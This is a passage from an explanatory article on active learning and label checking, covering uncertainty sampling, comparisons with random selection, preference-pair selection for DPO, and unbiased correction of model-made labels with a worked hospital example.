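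The simpler rules favour ambiguous examples, because ambiguity raises the uncertainty scores even when the model has nothing left to learn. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 messages are vague, and that a second nurse would disagree with 40% of the labels on these and 2% of the labels on the rest. In a random sample of 200 messages, about 20 would be vague and the second nurse would dispute about 12 labels. If a rule instead selects all 100 vague messages and then 100 clear ones, she would dispute 42. After training on these labels, the model would still give probabilities near 50% for vague messages, so the rule would keep selecting new ones as they arrive.

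Wrong labels similarly lead the rules to select more examples like the mislabeled ones. If a nurse mistakenly marks one rash as routine when her colleagues mark similar rashes as urgent, the model becomes less certain about rashes, so the software selects more of them. The extra labels may outweigh the mistake, but they use up the labeling budget on a question the nurses had already settled.

Gruber and colleagues point out that standard active learning assumes each example has one true label, annotators never err, and every example takes the same effort to label. An ambiguous message can violate all three assumptions. They distinguish plausible variation between annotators from mistakes. If three of five nurses call a message urgent, the best target may be 60%. A model that predicts 60% would then need no correction, but least-confidence sampling would still rank the message near the top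 of the labelling queue. One remedy in their survey compares the model's uncertainty with the annotators' uncertainty. This requires several labels per message, so if five nurses label each one, 200 labels cover only 40 messages.

Picking the most uncertain examples also wastes labels on near-copies, because the model is about equally uncertain about all of them. *KA2L* (2026), which selects data for fine-tuning language models, includes a comparison method that makes near-copies less likely to be picked. The method picks each new example with a probability proportional to its entropy times its squared distance from the nearest example already chosen. A message with an entropy of 0.69 at a distance of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.007. One with an entropy of 0.3 at a distance of 1 gets a weight of 0.3, so it is over 40 times as likely to be picked.

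### Is it better than choosing at random?

Random selection takes no extra work and covers the pool in proportion, so it is the standard to beat. *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (Lowell, Lipton and Wallace, 2019) found that the gains from active learning did not carry over reliably between models and tasks. Examples chosen with one model were also not consistently better than random ones for training the model that replaced it. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti et al., 2021) found that many active-learning methods failed to beat random selection on questions about images. The methods tended to select groups of examples that the models could not learn, such as questions that need outside knowledge.

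Even a successful rule tends to bring modest gains. These accuracies come from a classification test in *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025):

| Selection | Halfway through | Three quarters through | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 58.2% | 60.4% | 61.9% |
| Least confidence | 59.1% | 61.6% | 63.4% |
| Margin | 59.4% | 61.8% | 63.4% |
| BALD | 58.8% | 61.3% | 62.8% |
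| BADGE | 60.5% | 63.1% | 64.6% |

Margin finished only 1.5 percentage points ahead of random selection. But it had reached 61.8% three quarters of the way through, so it needed about a quarter fewer labels to match random selection's final result. This is a real saving for a hospital that pays nurses to read messages. BALD did slightly worse than the simpler rules despite its better rationale. BADGE, which did best, represents each example by the change that training on it would make to the model, and picks a batch in which these changes are large and different from one another.

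These methods are harder to apply when fine-tuning a language model. *KA2L* rules out the traditional gradient-based scores as infeasible for large models. In its comparison, it computes each prompt's uncertainty only once, before training, so it can select examples that teach what the model has already learned from others. *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (2025) does apply BADGE to a small language model, using a random projection to compress the gradients. BADGE worked better there with gradients computed from text the model had generated than with gradients computed from the correct answers.

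### Examples for a prompt

A language model can also learn from a few labelled examples in its prompt, without retraining. *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (Margatina et al., 2023) compared ways of choosing these examples and found that those similar to the test questions worked best, ahead of both examples the model was uncertain about and random ones. This makes sense because the few examples have to show the model what the task looks like, and borderline cases illustrate it poorly.

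Later methods still use uncertainty, but in different roles. *ALLabel* (2025) selects examples for recognising names and other entities in text. It chooses the first four fifths in two stages and only the last fifth by uncertainty. Its language models did not supply class probabilities, so it treats a text as uncertain if it has little in common with the examples already selected. This is closer to a search for gaps in coverage than to a measure of the models' own uncertainty.

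*Monocle* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) chooses examples for a model that grades long texts. The model scores each passage and the whole text several times. A passage's uncertainty is the spread of its scores plus a share of the spread for the whole text. People then score the most uncertain passages, and their scores become examples in the prompt. If the model scores one passage 6, 6, 7 and 6 and another 3, 8, 5 and 9, a person would score the second. A passage that gets the same wrong score every time would never reach a person, for the same reasons that sampling misses confident errors.

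### Preference data

Developers also pay people to say which of two answers is better. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses such pairs to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. In the online version, the model generates both answers during training. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random pairs with pairs chosen by an active-learning method, using four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. Other models judged the pairs in place of people.

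The method first keeps the prompts with the highest naive entropy, a score from the second section that also rises with varied wording and longer answers. From those prompts, it keeps the answer pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward, which measures how much more probable DPO has made each answer. These are the pairs whose order the model has already learned most strongly, whereas margin sampling would choose the pairs with the smallest gap. The model learns little from a label on such a strongly ordered pair unless the label contradicts that order, in which case it can learn a lot.

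The active method did not consistently beat random selection. A strong reward model, acting as the judge, preferred the trained Qwen3-1.7B's answers to the original's 50–60% of the time, whether pairs were chosen actively or at random. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, random pairs did better. The active method also took about 20 times as long per round, and Oh and colleagues found no saving in expensive human labels to make up for it.

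Active selection did help in one case, training Gemma-2B to be harmless. With random pairs, some runs collapsed, and the model's average score on general benchmarks fell by 10 to 12 points with two of the judges. With actively chosen pairs, the score barely changed. The stronger models showed much smaller differences. Oh and colleagues tested only one active method, and *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) lists several others, including some that choose comparisons as a set, based on the information they provide together. Their results are therefore strong evidence against the method they tested, but weaker evidence against active selection in general.

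*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) reports the opposite outcome. Its method keeps the pairs that are hardest according to the model's implicit rewards. Models trained on these pairs consistently beat those trained on other selections and often matched those trained on the full data. But the method selects from pairs that are already labeled, so it saves training time but not annotation. It also runs the risk described above, since a model that has learned the right order will rate a mislabeled pair as hard.

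### What practitioners do

In *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*, Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2025) surveyed 144 people who work on language processing, mostly academics, and found that 63 had used active learning. The survey probably overstates the method's popularity, because the researchers wrote personally to 601 people who had published on it. Among respondents who had tried other ways to deal with a lack of labels but had not tried active learning, 49% said they lacked the expertise and 14% doubted that it works.

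The survey collected details of 33 projects with human annotators since 2020. Uncertainty sampling was the most common method for choosing examples to label. Most projects trained small language models such as BERT, and only two used a model with a billion parameters or more, so the results provide little evidence about fine-tuning today's large models. Respondents called 91% of the projects successful, but only 67% said active learning had been effective. Twenty-eight of the 33 would use it again.

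These are impressions, and a team that labels only the examples its software selects can't know how well a random selection would have worked. Some of the complaints match the experiments. Fifteen per cent mentioned bias in the sample, and the same share mentioned that the data depended on the model that had chosen it. Users of active learning most often named handling hard cases as an obstacle, and uncertainty sampling selects many such cases.

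### Checking labels that a model made

In many projects, language models now write the labels, and people check at most some of them. *Next Generation Active Learning* (Qi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses people only for the first 50 labels. After that, it combines the outputs of five language models into one label for each selected text. If the classifier being trained predicts a different label, the combined label gets less weight in the next round. The paper reports that such disagreement is an effective sign of a wrong label and that the results are comparable to those with human annotation. But the method selects texts the classifier is unsure about, so some disagreements must be the classifier's own mistakes, and giving those labels less weight weakens the corrections that would help it most.

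The best labels for people to check depend on how the labels will be used. Suppose a hospital wants to know how many of 1,000 messages are urgent. A language model labels 300 as urgent. Its only errors are 80 urgent messages that it misses, so the true number is 380. The model reports low confidence in 200 of its labels, which include 48 of the 80 errors. The other 32 errors are among the 800 confident labels. A nurse has time to check 100 labels.

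If she wants to correct as many labels as possible, she should check the least confident ones. If the errors are spread evenly through the low-confidence group, she will find 24 in her hundred checks, compared with about 8 in a random hundred. But these checks don't give her a good count of urgent messages, because they include none of the confident labels. Correcting the 24 errors brings the total to 324, which is 56 too low. If she assumes instead that the model missed urgent messages at the same rate everywhere, 24 in every 100, she gets 540, which is far too high.

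### Correcting the count

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, solve this by making the checks random but not equally likely. The researcher gives every item i a known probability πᵢ of a check, higher where the model is less certain, and a random draw decides. Let fᵢ be the model's label (1 for urgent, 0 otherwise), yᵢ the human label, and cᵢ 1 if a person checks the item and 0 if not. The estimated share of urgent messages among n is

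estimate = (1/n) × Σ [fᵢ + (yᵢ − fᵢ) × cᵢ/πᵢ].

The formula divides each correction by the probability of making it. Since cᵢ equals 1 with probability πᵢ, the ratio cᵢ/πᵢ averages 1 over repeated draws. The term in brackets therefore averages fᵢ + (yᵢ − fᵢ), which is yᵢ, the human label. This works for any probabilities above zero, so the estimate is unbiased even if the uncertainty scores used to set them are useless.

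In the hospital, the nurse could check each low-confidence label with a probability of 1/4 and each confident one with a probability of 1/16, or about 50 of each. On average, she finds 12 errors among the low-confidence labels, and each counts as 4, which makes 48. She also finds an average of 2 among the confident labels, and each counts as 16, which makes 32. Adding both to the model's 300 gives 380.

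The scores do affect how far a single estimate is likely to be from 380. If only these 1,000 messages matter, the variance of the estimated count is

Σ (yᵢ − fᵢ)² × (1/πᵢ − 1).

Each error among the low-confidence labels adds 3 to this sum, and each error among the confident ones adds 15. The next table uses the same number of errors (80) and the same checking probabilities, but changes where the errors are. The column on random checks shows how many equal-probability checks would give the same precision as these 100 checks.

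| Errors among the 200 low-confidence and 800 confident labels | AUROC | Average estimate | Standard deviation | Equivalent random checks | Count after correcting only the 100 least confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 and 8 | 0.88 | 380 | 18 | 192 | 336 |
| 48 and 32 | 0.72 | 380 | 25 | 114 | 324 |
| 8 and 72 | 0.45 | 380 | 33 | 68 | 304 |

With a good score, 100 checks give as precise an estimate as 192 random ones. With a score that points slightly the wrong way, they are only as precise as 68 random ones, but the estimate is still right on average. Correcting only the least confident labels gives too low a count in every row, and the error grows as the score gets worse.

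Zrnic and Candès report that their method can save over 80% of the labels that classical methods need. Much of such a saving can come from the model's labels rather than its uncertainty. In the middle row, a nurse who ignored the model and labelled random messages would need about 274 labels for the same precision. Correcting the model's labels with random checks takes 114, and choosing those checks by confidence score takes 100.

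The method has three conditions. First, the researcher has to choose which labels to check by random draw, because a nurse who also checks a few that seem odd changes the probabilities in an unknown way. Second, every label that the model could have gotten wrong needs a nonzero chance of being checked. Third, the sample has to be large, because the confidence intervals are exact only in the limit of large samples. In the top row, the nurse has a 60% chance of finding none of the eight confident errors. If she finds none, her estimate will tend to be too low and her interval too narrow, because her sample contains no evidence of such errors.

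Very small probabilities make this worse. If a confident label has a 1 in 500 chance of being checked, a single error found there adds 500 to the count. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that poor uncertainty scores can make estimates too noisy and intervals wide, and proposes a sampling method to guard against this. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, also call the original approach brittle. Their method learns from data how to turn the scores into checking probabilities, looking for the smooth rule that gives the lowest variance. In one test, they estimate how breast cancer subtypes differ between demographic groups, using a model that predicts the subtype from tissue images.

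### A test on 37 labelling tasks

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested how much such checks help social scientists. They had 18 language models label texts for 37 tasks and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They then compared the conclusions with those reached using human labels for all the texts. With model labels alone, the conclusion was wrong in about 31% of cases for the best models and 50% for the smallest.

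They then added 25 to 1,000 human labels, choosing the texts in three ways. Random sampling gave every text the same chance of being chosen. Low-confidence sampling took the texts where the model stated the lowest confidence. For active sampling, they trained a second model to predict labelling errors from the labels and stated confidence, then sampled texts mostly in proportion to the predicted error, with 10% uniform sampling for stability.

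The choice among the three made little difference, whether the researchers used the human labels alone or combined them with the model's. There are several possible reasons. The stated confidence was poorly calibrated, and if it also ranked errors poorly, the low-confidence texts were close to a random sample. Even a fairly good ranking helps only a little, as the middle row of the hospital table shows. A sample of difficult texts misstates how common a category is, but these hypotheses compare two groups, so the distortion may largely cancel out if it affects both equally. Baumann and colleagues also removed texts on which the annotators disagreed, which excluded many of the ambiguous cases that low-confidence sampling would have favoured.

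How the researchers used the human labels mattered far more. When they replaced the model's labels with human ones where available and kept the rest, they found a difference in 30–38% of the cases where the full human labels showed none. With 100 random human labels and no model labels, this happened in about 10% of cases. Confidence-driven inference, a method from Gligorić and colleagues that combines active sampling with a correction like that of Zrnic and Candès, cut the rate to the intended 5%. But correction methods also missed real differences more often than the uncorrected mixture did, by up to 60 percentage points.

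With 1,000 human labels, ignoring the language model gave the best results on average, with wrong conclusions in about 20% of cases. The model's labels were much more useful in the hospital example, and the models' error rates may explain the difference. When people check a small random sample of the data, the variance of the corrected estimate depends on the model's error rate, while the variance of an estimate from human labels alone depends on p(1 − p), where p is the share of texts in the category. The hospital's model mislabeled about 8% of messages, and p(1 − p) was 24%, so its labels helped a great deal. If a category covers only 10% of texts, p(1 − p) is 9%, and a model that mislabels 9% of texts adds nothing to the human labels unless the method gives its labels less weight.
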